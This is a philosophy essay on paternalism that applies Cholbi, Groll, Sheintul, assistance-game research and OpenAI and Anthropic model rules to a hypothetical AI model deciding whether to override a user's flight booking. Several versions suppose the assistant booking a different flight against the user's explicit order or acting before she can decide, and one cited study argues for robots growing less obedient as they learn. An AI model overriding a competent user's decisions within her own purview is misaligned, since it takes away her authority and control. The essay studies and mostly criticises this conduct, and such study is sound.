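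Surgeons can't always wait for an anaesthetised patient to wake before making a decision, though. Angelos, a professor of surgery, thinks "limited paternalism" in the operating room is sometimes the best that surgeons can offer. Some of this may not be paternalism, because a patient who agrees to an operation also agrees to let the surgeon handle whatever comes up during it. Mrs Murray's sterilisation was a separate decision that could have waited. The decision about Mara's flight could have waited too, unless the morning seats were about to sell out while she slept.

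### Recognition, discrimination and satisfaction

Cholbi ranks ways of taking over a person's decision by how intrusive they are, based on a division of practical reasoning into three powers. Recognition is the power to see that an option has merit, discrimination is the power to choose among the options one recognises, and satisfaction is the power to carry out the choice.

Cholbi illustrates them with a recovered alcoholic who wants to keep her adult son from drinking. She could interfere with his power of recognition by making sure he hardly notices alcohol exists, taking him only to restaurants that don't serve it, changing the channel during advertisements and keeping him away from friends who drink. She could interfere with discrimination by exaggerating the dangers. If he had already decided not to drink, she could interfere with satisfaction by hiding an invitation to a bar. Cholbi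 makes all three cases deceptive so that deceit can't explain why one seems worse than another.

He thinks that interfering with recognition is the most objectionable and interfering with satisfaction the least, because each power sets the task for the next. What the son sees as worth considering limits what he can choose, and what he chooses determines what he has to carry out. Once the son has decided not to drink, he faces much the same practical problem as anyone else who has made that decision, so his mother's help replaces little that is distinctive of him. If she controls what he can even consider, she takes over much more of his identity as an agent. She also shows more mistrust, because she won't rely on him even to think about drinking.

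The ranking of powers applies only when the end is the same. Cholbi notes that a person may object far more to interference with attending the church of his choice than with buying his favourite pasta. The ranking also covers only how paternalistic an act is, not how wrong it is overall. Tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be worse overall than lying to her about how it tastes, although the lie interferes with a more fundamental power. Still, a conscientious paternalist should interfere with the least fundamental power that will achieve the aim.

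If the assistant left the late flight out of Mara's search results, it would interfere with recognition. Cholbi would probably place version B under discrimination, where he puts hard paternalism, which prevents people from acting on ends they have knowingly and voluntarily chosen. Version E belongs under satisfaction if Mara's aim was to reach her destination that night. Version C is harder to place, because the assistant changes neither what Mara would notice nor how she would weigh it, and it finishes acting before she has used any of the three powers. Cholbi's scheme fits interference with someone's deliberation better than it fits acts that bypass deliberation.

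### Deferring to someone who chooses badly

Deference is hardest to defend when the other person is plainly making a mistake. Groll calls this problem hard in his 2012 article and leaves it open, but Cholbi tries to solve it.

He starts from the idea that respecting people means respecting the boundaries between them. To respect Mara's ends is to assume that she has adequate reasons for them, even if those reasons wouldn't be adequate for somebody else. That assumption will sometimes be false, because anyone who can reason will sometimes reason badly. But if we deferred to people only when they were right, we would be respecting their conclusions and not their ability to reach them. Similarly, an election official who threw away ill-informed ballots would not be respecting the right to vote.

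Cholbi finds support in what Ian Carter calls "opacity respect". We can't help noticing that some people reason better than others, but we can refuse to make that a reason for how we treat them. We still have to look closely enough to know whether someone has a minimum of ability. If she falls below that minimum, we protect or restore her capacity to decide instead of deferring to her.

Taken strictly, Carter's rule might forbid even a reminder, if the assistant sent it because Mara had regretted six late flights. That seems excessive, since Bob's doctor may try to persuade him. It makes more sense to let the assistant use her record to decide what to tell her, but not to decide whether to obey her.

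Cholbi's position also contains a tension, because he thinks a large enough benefit can justify paternalism. If Mara's decision excludes considerations of her own good, it is unclear how a large benefit to her could count when a small one doesn't. Perhaps a decision excludes such considerations only until the stakes are high enough, but Cholbi doesn't say how high that is. A night's sleep surely falls short, but the omission would matter more for an assistant that managed someone's medication.

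### Is there a right to be the one who decides?

In 2012, Groll resisted the seemingly natural conclusion that Mara has a right to decide if other people must set aside their views about her good. He imagined Eleanor, who owns a large company and bans trans fats from its cafeteria for her employees' good, although they unanimously oppose the ban. This seems wrong, but it is odd to say that she violated her employees' rights, since she could have imposed the same ban to save money.

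One could reply that the employees have a right that Eleanor not act solely for their good. But Zella would violate the same right, and she seems to do nothing wrong. She bans trans fats because her employees have petitioned her to. She judges that the ban would be good for them and doesn't think she needs their permission, so she treats their will as substantively decisive at most. Groll suggested that the difference lies in the two women's attitudes. Eleanor refuses to defer partly because she expects her employees to fail to use the sound judgment they are capable of, and Zella doesn't expect this.

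Groll (2014) then compared two accounts of medical paternalism. On one, a clinician usurps the patient's authority to decide, and on the other, she acts only or overridingly out of concern for the patient's good. He slightly preferred the second. By 2018 critics, including de Marneffe, had more or less persuaded Groll that an insulting motive isn't what makes paternalism wrong. He now argued that all paternalism towards a competent adult violates that person's right to be the only one who acts solely or overridingly for their own good. Rob violates this right by hiding his car keys. The right isn't absolute, so paternalism can still be justified.

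Groll also suspects that rival theories implicitly rely on rights. To say that A substituted his judgment for B's implies that the decision was B's to make. By contrast, an ice hockey coach can substitute one player for another without taking anything from the player who comes off.

Sheintul objects that Groll's view makes ordinary kindness look like a wrong. She argues that even a justified infringement of a right normally leaves something owing, such as an apology, but Amy wouldn't owe Sam an apology for a birthday book he was delighted to have. Amy could also hardly assume that Sam had waived a right, since they are co-workers. Sheintul thinks that if paternalism always infringes a right, it is a right against other people taking over matters in one's own sphere, though she doesn't commit herself to the existence of this right.

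The two rights differ over small favours. Suppose the airline offers a free seat with more legroom on the flight Mara ordered, and the assistant accepts it for her comfort. Groll has to find an implicit authorisation, whereas Sheintul can say that the assistant has taken over nothing important. Sheintul's description seems more natural, though it depends on knowing how far Mara's sphere extends.

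Sheintul also distinguishes being authorised from believing one is. If Amy doesn't care whether Sam wants the book, that reflects badly on her character, but whether she infringes his right depends on whether the present was in fact welcome. Companies can easily confuse the two, because they may sincerely believe users welcome a feature the users have never heard of.

### What Mara's standing order covers

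Both accounts of the right allow delegation. Cholbi explains that when someone gives minimally rational consent, she supplies the judgment that the other person would otherwise have replaced. Consent doesn't excuse everything, since the other person might have manipulated her into giving it.

In version D, Mara told the assistant to book what she would choose if she thought it through. The assistant treats this order as structurally decisive, and following it means weighing money against sleep, much as Carl's surrogate weighs his interests. This weighing isn't paternalistic, because Mara asked for it. Refusing to do it on the grounds that she ought to learn to plan her own trips would be more paternalistic.

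Mara's order authorises the assistant to predict what she would choose, not to judge what is good for her. If she would still take the cheap flight on reflection, the assistant has to buy it, however tired she will be. The order also doesn't necessarily cover a morning fare at three times the price, or a hotel for the night before. Mrs Murray's consent to a caesarean didn't extend to her future fertility. Groll makes a similar point about couples. He thinks they give each other a wide but limited permission to look after one another, which he calls an "authority swap". Mara might have agreed to the hotel if the assistant had asked, but that is hypothetical consent, and she gave no such order.

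### When a later order conflicts with an earlier one

Suppose Mara gave the standing order in March, and in October she writes "book the late flight", knowing everything she knows in version B. In medicine, the later decision governs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry, doctors may not go ahead with a substantial intervention once a capable adult withholds consent, even if she had repeatedly consented before changing her mind. (The entry makes an exception for severe danger to third parties.)

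The Hospitalist describes a patient who agreed to a potentially life-saving operation and refused it a few hours later. Doctors let patients change their minds, but this man explained his refusal by saying "this is all a movie", and a resident noticed that his reasoning seemed to have changed. His doctors therefore had to ask whether he was still able to decide, which is separate from whether his decision was wise.

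Nothing in Mara's October message suggests that she can't choose a flight, so the assistant should buy the late one. If it bought the morning flight because it predicted that a reflective Mara would prefer it, and because she told it in March to act on such predictions, it would be using her permission to overrule her. That would turn version D into version B. She seems to want an exception for this trip, so the October order needn't cancel the standing one.

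The case is harder if Mara foresaw the later order. Suppose she knows that she books badly when she is up late, and tells the assistant to book the morning flight and ignore anything she says to the contrary after midnight. Ulysses did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him, however much he begged. In Ulysses contracts, psychiatric patients consent in advance to forced treatment for times when they are incompetent. Cholbi doesn't regard the force as paternalistic, because the patient consented to it. But only the patient's earlier decision has authority, because he isn't competent when he resists, whereas Mara is still competent after midnight, though tired.

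If the assistant always follows the later order, Mara can't bind herself at all, and if it always follows the earlier one, a competent adult can't change her mind about her own trip. Groll's distinction doesn't determine which order to follow, since both are hers. It does rule out choosing the order that leads to the better flight, because the assistant would then be deciding what was good for her and citing whichever order agreed with its decision.

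Philosophers have debated a more serious version of this conflict about dementia. As Groll reports, Ronald Dworkin gives priority to interests that only a competent person can have. Rebecca Dresser would sometimes set aside a patient's earlier instructions if the patient's present life offers enough pleasure. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease are still competent to decide matters of basic well-being, and that we should often respect their current wishes. Her point that competence depends on the decision seems the most useful for Mara, who may be too tired after midnight to compare mortgages but still able to choose a flight.

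A more modest instruction would avoid most of the difficulty. Mara could tell the assistant to hold any request she makes after midnight and check with her at breakfast. She would make the final decision herself, only a few hours later, and the late flight would still be on sale at the same fare.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a person has cancelled a standing order. MDedge's *Informed Consent* presents a teaching case about an unconscious motorcyclist with a ruptured spleen, for whom the surgeon recommends an operation and a blood transfusion. An old card in his wallet identifies him as a Jehovah's Witness who should never receive blood, but a diagonal line runs across that part of the card. He may have changed his mind, and nobody can ask him. If Mara mentions in passing that she has been too fussy about flights, the assistant may be just as unsure whether her order from March still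 stands, but it can ask her.

### Silence and default settings

Many people might have an assistant that behaves as it does in version D without having asked for this, because the product came with the setting on and they left it alone. Groll gives some reason to think that silence can amount to permission. He suggests that people who buy presents have the recipient's tacit permission, which she withdraws if she makes it clear that she resents the presents. A professor may require students to hand in drafts they would rather not write, because part of being a student is letting the professor organise the class for their benefit. A company could argue that anyone who uses an assistant likewise lets it look after her interests.

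But students know what professors do, and people know about birthdays. People have no comparably settled understanding of software that departs from its user's orders, and someone who has never heard of a setting expresses no preference by leaving it on. At most, silence seems to authorise behaviour that the user knew about and could easily have switched off.

A default that fills the gaps in "arrange my trip" might meet that standard. It still couldn't justify the booking in version B. Mara's informed order for a particular flight overrides even a standing order she gave explicitly, so it must also override a default she merely failed to switch off. A company would have even less excuse for relying on her silence in version C, where the assistant acted so that she wouldn't have a chance to speak.

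## Instructions to an AI assistant: commands or evidence of preference

Suppose Mara tells her AI assistant to book the late flight. If her order settles which flight it buys, the assistant only has to work out what she ordered. Much AI research instead treats whatever people say and do as evidence of what they want. Under that approach, her order is usually strong evidence, but other evidence can outweigh it.

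### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this idea its standard form, now known as the assistance game. A person and a machine play together, and both are scored by the person's reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much she wants it. Only the person knows the function. The machine starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for what the function might be, and revises it based on what she does.

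An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers people's rewards from their behaviour. But a machine that watched someone drink coffee every morning and adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. In the assistance game, the machine's goal is always to get the person what she wants, and it gets better at this as it learns her preferences. The older method also assumes that people act as if no machine were there, so it doesn't account for people changing their behaviour to teach the machine.

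The paper uses an example to show why teaching matters. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she considered only her own output, she would make two staples. A robot that didn't know how strong her preference was would then make 90 more staples, worth 45.9 to her, although 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 but shows the robot that she hardly minds which she gets.

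Telling the robot what she wants would be easier still, and an order is a very direct way of teaching. In this game, an order matters for what it reveals about her reward, just as the two staples did, and has no special authority.

### What one order tells the assistant

In version B, Mara knows when the late flight lands and orders it anyway. Suppose that before she said anything, the assistant thought the morning flight was better for her with probability 0.8 and the late one with probability 0.2. The better flight gives her one more unit of reward than the other.

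How far her order should change these numbers depends on how often she orders the better option. Researchers commonly assume what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of a choice is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its expected utility. For two options one unit apart, the chance that someone picks the better one is

e^β / (1 + e^β).

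The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably she picks the better flight. She chooses at random when β is zero and almost never picks the worse flight when β is large.

The assistant then applies Bayes' rule. It compares the chance that Mara would order the late flight if it were better with the chance that she would order it if it were worse. The first is e^β times the second, so the prior odds of 1 to 4 become e^β to 4, and the probability that the late flight is better, given that she ordered it, is

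e^β / (4 + e^β).

| β | Chance that Mara picks the better flight | Probability that the late flight is better, after her order | What the assistant books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Morning |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 | Morning |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Either |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.65 | Late |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.83 | Late |

At β = 1 the assistant has moved a long way towards Mara's view but still overrides her. It begins to obey once β passes ln 4, where she picks the better flight 80 per cent of the time. That accuracy matches the assistant's prior of 0.8, and the two always match when the stakes are the same either way. The assistant obeys Mara if it considers her more reliable than its own forecast. When it overrides her because it considers its forecast more reliable, it literally meets Shiffrin's superiority condition, that the paternalist acts on the grounds that the paternalist's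 own judgment is better.

The assistant therefore obeys Mara less as it learns more about her. If watching her travel for a year raised its prior from 0.8 to 0.95, it would follow her instructions only if she were right more than 95 per cent of the time.

Oddly, the assistant is also readier to overrule Mara when less is at stake. Her reliability depends on β multiplied by the difference between the options. If the flights were two units apart, β = 1 would make her 88 per cent reliable, and the assistant would obey. If they were half a unit apart, it would overrule her until β reached about 2.8. This is because, in the model, people choose more accurately when more is at stake, though it isn't obvious that they choose mortgages more reliably than sandwiches. Cholbi takes nearly the opposite view, that a large benefit can justify paternalism where a small one can't.

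Adding Harsanyi's value of free choice would only move the threshold. At β = 1, the late flight is worse for Mara by 0.19 units on average, so the assistant should book it if she values having her order followed by more than that. With a prior of 0.9, the gap would be 0.54.

### Where the estimate of reliability comes from

An assistant can't infer β from Mara's choices alone. If she has taken nine late flights, she may like them and choose well, or dislike them and choose badly, and both explanations predict the same bookings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones, such as that people systematically do what they least want, which would make β negative. With β = −1, Mara's order for the late flight would lower the probability that it was better for her from 0.2 to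 0.08, and greater effort to get it would count as stronger evidence that she didn't want it.

Something other than her choices has to break the tie. Her complaints after six late flights could, if the assistant takes complaints as a better guide to what she wants than bookings. That seems sensible, but it is an assumption the designers have to make.

A single number also describes people's choices crudely. Boltzmann rationality models mistakes as random noise, but psychologists have found that people make systematic errors, such as weighing losses more heavily than equal gains or changing their answer when a question is reworded. Mara may be excellent at comparing fares and poor at predicting how tired she will be. If the assistant averages the two into one β, it will underrate her judgment about fares and overrate her predictions of tiredness.

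The assistant can also go wrong in version E, where Mara doesn't know that the last train leaves before her flight lands. Her order was good given what she believed, so the assistant should revise its estimate of her beliefs and leave β unchanged. If it lowers β, it treats a missing fact as poor judgment and will trust her less about her next trip, when she may have all the facts.

### Milli and colleagues on obedience

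In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked what is lost when a robot always obeys. In their model, a person gives an order in each round and a robot chooses whether to carry it out. A blindly obedient robot always does. The alternative is a robot that estimates the person's reward from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best according to that estimate.

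They proved that if the rival weighs every possible reward by its probability, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. An imperfect person sometimes orders the wrong thing, and a robot that always obeys carries out every mistaken order. In the long run the rival gains most with the least rational people, but it gains more slowly because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

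The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct, and much of the paper is about what happens when it isn't. In that case, according to the paper, the advantage of autonomy can turn into "rebellion regret". Suppose the assistant's model of Mara covers only fares and arrival times, with cheaper and earlier both counting as better. Mara orders a flight because an old friend will be on it, though another on the list is cheaper and lands earlier. The model cannot represent her reason, and no weighting of fare against arrival time could justify the order, so the assistant will never carry it out.

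In their simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the true model, and still did better than those that always obeyed. A model with more features can explain more orders, so a designer who is unsure whether Mara cares about window seats should include them in the model.

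A robot can instead ignore its prior and look for the reward that makes the person's orders most likely. In Mara's case the 0.8 would have no effect, and the assistant would book the late flight at any β above zero. Milli and colleagues showed that a robot of this kind is at least as obedient to a first order as any other robot that acts on an estimated reward, and that a wrong figure for the person's reliability doesn't change what it does. (Their β is reversed, so a low value means a reliable person.) But if Mara had ordered the morning flight on nine earlier trips exactly like this one, the robot would treat her tenth order, for the late flight, as a mistake. It would then be overruling her because of her own earlier orders, which is easier to defend to her than relying on a designer's guess about travellers.

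They also suggested a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever it thinks of them, and checks whether each order, considered separately, makes sense under its model. If too many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

They advised that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime. This gives Mara rather fragile protection. The assistant defers to her because its model of her may be wrong, so it has less reason to defer as the model improves.

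### What has changed since 2017

Assistance games have grown larger. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies mostly used small grid worlds with about ten possible rewards or fewer, and goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has roughly 10^400 possible rewards, so it is no longer fair to dismiss assistance games as toys. But a larger game still needs a model of how people behave, and a designer can't determine how reliable Mara is just by adding computing power.

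A more important change is in how a machine should interpret people's actions. In the flight example, a high enough β always justifies following the order, because only someone better off on the late flight would reliably order it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that this guarantee fails when one action suits two goals.

In their example a person and a robot build a shape from blocks, and the robot doesn't know which of two shapes she has in mind. Two blocks are already stacked. The shape she wants requires the next block to go at the side, while the rival shape could be continued at the side or on top. She puts her block at the side. If b is the probability the robot first gave to her shape, then a robot that assumes she is working as if alone can raise that probability to at most

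2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, the same value as for Mara's late flight, the limit is one third no matter how rational the robot takes her to be, so it builds the rival shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot builds the rival shape with even more confidence, and she has no move that would correct it.

Their remedy is for the robot to assume that she chose her move with the robot in mind. If she had wanted the rival shape, she could have put her block on top and left no doubt. Since she didn't, the robot infers that she wants the other one. In the class of games they study, the robot can identify the goal from a single move read this way. Other researchers worry that such a robot will go wrong when people aren't trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result.

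Mara's order is a much plainer signal than a block. She said "book the late flight" to get the assistant to book it, so the assistant should give her words more weight than an idle click on the listing. But this only improves its grasp of what she is trying to get. By definition, the person in an assistance game knows her own reward, and her mistakes lie in acting on it. An assistant that books what a calmer and better-informed Mara would choose doubts whether the actual Mara knows what she wants, and reading her signals more carefully won't remove that doubt.

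Sometimes the assistant does know something that Mara doesn't. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models a human leader who gives instructions and an assistant that has different information and can override them to prevent harm. One result is a "safety trap", in which the system avoids harm indefinitely but never achieves what the person wanted. In version E, an assistant that refused every flight landing after the last train and suggested no alternative would keep Mara out of the arrivals hall, but it would also prevent her trip.

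### The order as a command

On the opposing view, Mara's order is a command. The assistant must set aside its own opinion about what is good for her, however well founded, much as a human agent must follow a client's lawful instructions. It may still use what it knows about her to interpret the order, for example to work out which flight she meant if two land after eleven, but it must then carry the order out.

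The two views differ most when the forecast is very reliable. Suppose the assistant is 99.9 per cent sure that Mara would be better off in the morning. If her order is evidence of what she prefers, that forecast should outweigh almost any order she could give, but if it is a command, the assistant has good reason to say something to her before paying.

Someone who takes the evidence view can ask why Mara would want an assistant that gets her less of what she wants, since Milli and colleagues' theorem seems to show that it would serve her worse. But the theorem measures only how much reward she receives, so who decided matters only if somebody has included it in the reward. She can also have the better forecaster whenever she likes by giving the standing order in version D, but she can't easily get her authority back from an assistant that treats everything she says, including "do as I say",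 as more data.

If the assistant's obedience depends on a hidden estimate of Mara's reliability, she also can't tell in advance whether an order will work. She would soon learn to exaggerate, saying she must be on the late flight when she would only like to be. Her orders would then be worse evidence of her preferences than before, and the assistant might reasonably lower its estimate of her reliability.

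The command view also has problems. Taken too literally, it gives people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. It does little for Mara in version E, where she has ordered something that won't get her home. Most people who favour the view therefore want the assistant to do more than comply.

### Asking, objecting and fitting the role

The obvious response is to ask Mara whether she is sure, and the evidence view can both justify the question and estimate how much it is worth. At β = 1, after Mara's order, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.60 to the morning flight being better. Suppose her answer is as reliable as her order and independent of it. If she says yes, the probability that the late flight is better rises to 0.65 and the assistant obeys. If she changes her mind, it books the morning flight. Asking raises its chance of booking the better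 flight from 0.60 to 0.73, so the question is worth asking if it inconveniences her by less than about 0.14 of a unit.

However, it is generous to assume that Mara's answer would be independent of her original instruction. If she would repeat herself for the same reasons, her answer adds no evidence, and on the evidence view the assistant should override her without asking. On the command view, the assistant asks in order to check that she has the facts and to give her a chance to reconsider. If she says "yes, I know", it books the late flight.

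Objecting and then complying works the same way, except that the assistant doesn't wait for a reply. It could book the late seat and mention that she complained about the last six. This seems right for a flight she can cancel for free. For the non-refundable ticket in version E, asking first would be better, since an objection is not much use to her after she has paid.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI system with broad duties can't simply aim to satisfy people's preferences, because these shift over time and with context. A single reward function also can't capture a person's values outside narrow tasks in which she is willing to trade everything off on one scale. The paper proposes that systems instead meet the normative standards that suit their social role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate and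 agree on those standards.

On this approach, whether the assistant should overrule Mara depends on what a good assistant does with a clear order it thinks unwise, not on β. Most people would probably say it should object and then make the booking. Roles also explain why the answer varies. We expect someone who arranges travel to follow instructions about flights, but we might expect a system that dispenses medication to refuse a double dose.

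The weakness is that nobody has yet settled the role of a general-purpose assistant. It may book flights, manage a budget and remind its user to go to bed, and it would handle the late flight differently under the standards for a travel agent, an accountant or a nurse. Negotiation might produce an answer, but until then the company that builds the assistant decides what a good one is.

*Positive Alignment* would let users decide whether an AI system follows every instruction alike or holds them to their long-term aims. It says AI systems should support people's flourishing, but warns that this can turn into paternalism if a system hides its assumptions about the good life and presents its nudges as benevolent. The paper calls it "consented guidance" when users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their own higher-order goals, and "technocratic imposition" when somebody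 else defines or enforces those goals. It would therefore allow a system to resist what Mara says she wants now if she has asked it to, as in version D. It would condemn version B, where she had not authorised this, even if the assistant was right about her higher-order goals.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Two large developers have published rules for their models, and both documents take a middle position. Anthropic published the current rules for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), on 21 January 2026. Under it, Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview", which is close to Shiffrin's sphere of legitimate agency. For example, if a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with,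 Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug as the user wishes.

The same passage asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". It lists autonomy and wellbeing among several things that Claude should "appropriately balance". Taken literally, this asks Claude to do what Carl's surrogate did and weigh a user's right to decide against her wellbeing. On a bad enough night, that could lead Claude to go against Mara's wishes. But in the bug example, Claude voices any concerns and then follows the user's wishes. If that example is the guide, the assistant in version B should mention Mara's tiredness and book the late flight.

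OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wants models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and to understand people's intentions and values. The Spec is now based on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's description of this value: "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

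That phrase alone could justify the morning flight, since sleep matters to Mara. But *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, from the French technology site Clubic, reports that OpenAI also considers it paternalistic for a model to secretly decide what users really want, and that it tells its models not to confuse a prediction with a decision the user has made. Mara's assistant did nothing in secret, so the objection to secrecy doesn't apply, but the rule about predictions does, at least in versions B and C. In C, the assistant acted on a prediction alone, before Mara could decide.

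Clubic describes an example much like Mara's. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask him one simple question and place the order if he confirms that he wants an exception. His later request takes priority, but the earlier one gives him a chance to reconsider. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, the model shouldn't ask at all. The limits are firmer when the model acts on someone's behalf. Before booking a business trip to London, it should propose a $4,000 budget cap and a 24-hour deadline, and it must not exceed those limits even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

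The new Spec lets models fill gaps from what they know about someone. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helps a user compare job offers. It may assume she still wants predictable hours because she once said so, as long as it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. Version A could work the same way, with the assistant proposing the morning flight and adding that it had assumed she would rather sleep than save the difference.

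These rules reflect a choice about whose judgment a model should act on. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models are to follow a chain of command that runs from OpenAI through developers to users, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. OpenAI takes this approach because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Its position is closer to the command view, though Mara's orders count only within limits that OpenAI and the developer have set.

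Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new versions line by line, complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The criticism fits the fondant example. The user had asked for help with his impulses, only a pudding was at stake, and one question settled the matter. A more instructive example would be a user who has never asked for such help, has regretted six late flights and is about to book a seventh.

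Published rules also don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers, all now old, against rules that three of those developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had published by then. When these three companies' models were tested against their own developer's rules and marked by that developer's own model, Anthropic's complied about 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 and Google's 64. Some of the failures were marking errors. For example, one OpenAI rule required models to help prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice, and the markers failed answers that explained how to perform CPR.

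## Correcting means and correcting ends

Someone who rebooks Mara's flight for her own good may think that Mara chose a poor way to get what she wants, or that she wants the wrong thing. Means paternalism corrects how a person pursues her existing ends, while ends paternalism corrects or replaces the ends themselves. The designers of an assistant that acts on idealized preferences will usually want to say that it corrects only means, because its forecast starts from what Mara cares about. Whether that is true depends on how their model of a calm, well-informed Mara differs from the real one.

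### Weak and strong paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin calls the two positions weak and strong paternalism. A weak paternalist thinks it is legitimate to interfere with the means someone chooses when those means are likely to defeat her ends. If a driver really prefers safety to convenience, a weak paternalist may make her wear a seatbelt. A strong paternalist thinks that people's ends can also be mistaken, confused or irrational, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if she sincerely preferred the wind in her hair to being safer.

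Dworkin also imagines a man about to jump out of a window. If the man believes he will float gently to the ground, he is wrong about a fact, and a weak paternalist may hold him back. If he is jumping because he believes it is important to be spontaneous, a weak paternalist must let him jump. The fall would be just as bad for him in both cases, and anyone who would restrain him in both is a strong paternalist, at least when a life is at stake.

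In *Merely Means Paternalist?*, Thoma (2023) prefers the term "means paternalism", partly to avoid confusion with Feinberg's soft paternalism, which permits interference only with choices that are essentially involuntary. A means paternalist may also overrule a voluntary choice, as long as it results from bad judgment about means, and could therefore rebook Mara's flight even if nobody had misled or hurried her.

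### Why correcting means seems milder

In *Future Imperfect*, Le Grand (2018) summarises a defence of means paternalism that he and Bill New made in a 2015 book. They call a government intervention paternalistic if it aims to address an individual's failure of judgment and to further that individual's own good. Psychologists and behavioural economists can show that people make mistakes in pursuing their ends, but no experiment can show that the ends are wrong, because ends are matters of value. Le Grand and New conclude that evidence of such mistakes can justify correcting means but not ends. Conly makes the same distinction, and Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

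Thoma lists four common reasons for deferring to people about their own good, and says paternalism about means looks less troubling on each of them. Suppose Mara wants to spend as little as possible and compares the two airfares, but forgets that the late flight means taking a taxi. If well-being consists in getting what one prefers, correcting her sum helps her get it. If we defer to people because they know their own good best, Mara has a greater advantage over the assistant in knowing what she cares about than in knowing taxi fares. If we defer because authorities should stay neutral between ideas of the good life, adding up fares is about as neutral as one can be.

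Quong, Shiffrin and Groll each give a version of the remaining reason, which is that acting for someone's good without deferring to her is insulting or intrusive. This reason helps the means paternalist much less, because Mara's travel arrangements were also hers to make. Shiffrin's definition makes no exception for means, and the friend who hid the smoker's cigarettes fully shared his end. Cholbi also counts replacing someone's judgment about how to pursue her ends as paternalism, although he thinks strong paternalism is generally more objectionable than weak.

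The method of correction also matters. Thoma distinguishes how intrusive a measure is from how little it defers to the person's judgment. An assistant that buys Mara a ticket because she got a sum wrong is more intrusive than one that tells her in a message that she ought to care more about sleep, even though only the message questions her ends. So the fact that the booking corrected only her means is at best a partial defence of it.

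### Five ways to idealize Mara

To predict what a calm and well-informed Mara would choose, the assistant can change the actual Mara in at least five ways:

1. Add a fact, such as the time of the last train.
2. Repair an inference, such as the sum that left out the taxi.
3. Discount a passing mood, such as a bad evening on which she can't bear the thought of an early alarm.
4. Change her attitude to risk, so that she no longer gambles on a tight connection.
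5. Revise her values, so that she cares more about sleep and less about money.

The plainest way to correct people's means is to give them a fact. Le Grand agrees with Hausman that informing people isn't paternalistic, because it leaves the judgment to them.

Repairing an inference is nearly as safe. If the late flight costs £60 plus £40 for a taxi, and the morning flight costs £85, then the morning flight is £15 cheaper overall, regardless of what anyone thinks Mara should want. But the assistant has to identify her end correctly. If her employer refunds taxis but not flights, she had good reason to leave out the taxi, and switching her to the morning flight costs her £25 more.

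Moods are a harder case. Le Grand and New identify four kinds of reasoning failure: limited technical ability, limited experience or imagination, limited willpower and limited objectivity. Le Grand's example of limited imagination is Jane, who is 18 and wants to buy cigarettes. She may know the risk of lung cancer but find it almost impossible to imagine being 65 and ill. Similarly, Mara, booking from her sofa, may know that she will land at midnight but be unable to imagine how it will feel. Correcting this failure of imagination seems to be a correction of means.

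However, Le Grand would not correct Jane merely for giving the future less weight than the present. He thinks that, apart from her uncertainty about the future, this weighting is part of her preferences, and a government has no reason to call it wrong. So the assistant has to find out whether Mara underestimates how tired she will be or predicts it exactly and doesn't much mind tonight. In both cases she would order the late flight and complain the next day, so the assistant can't tell which it is from six complaints.

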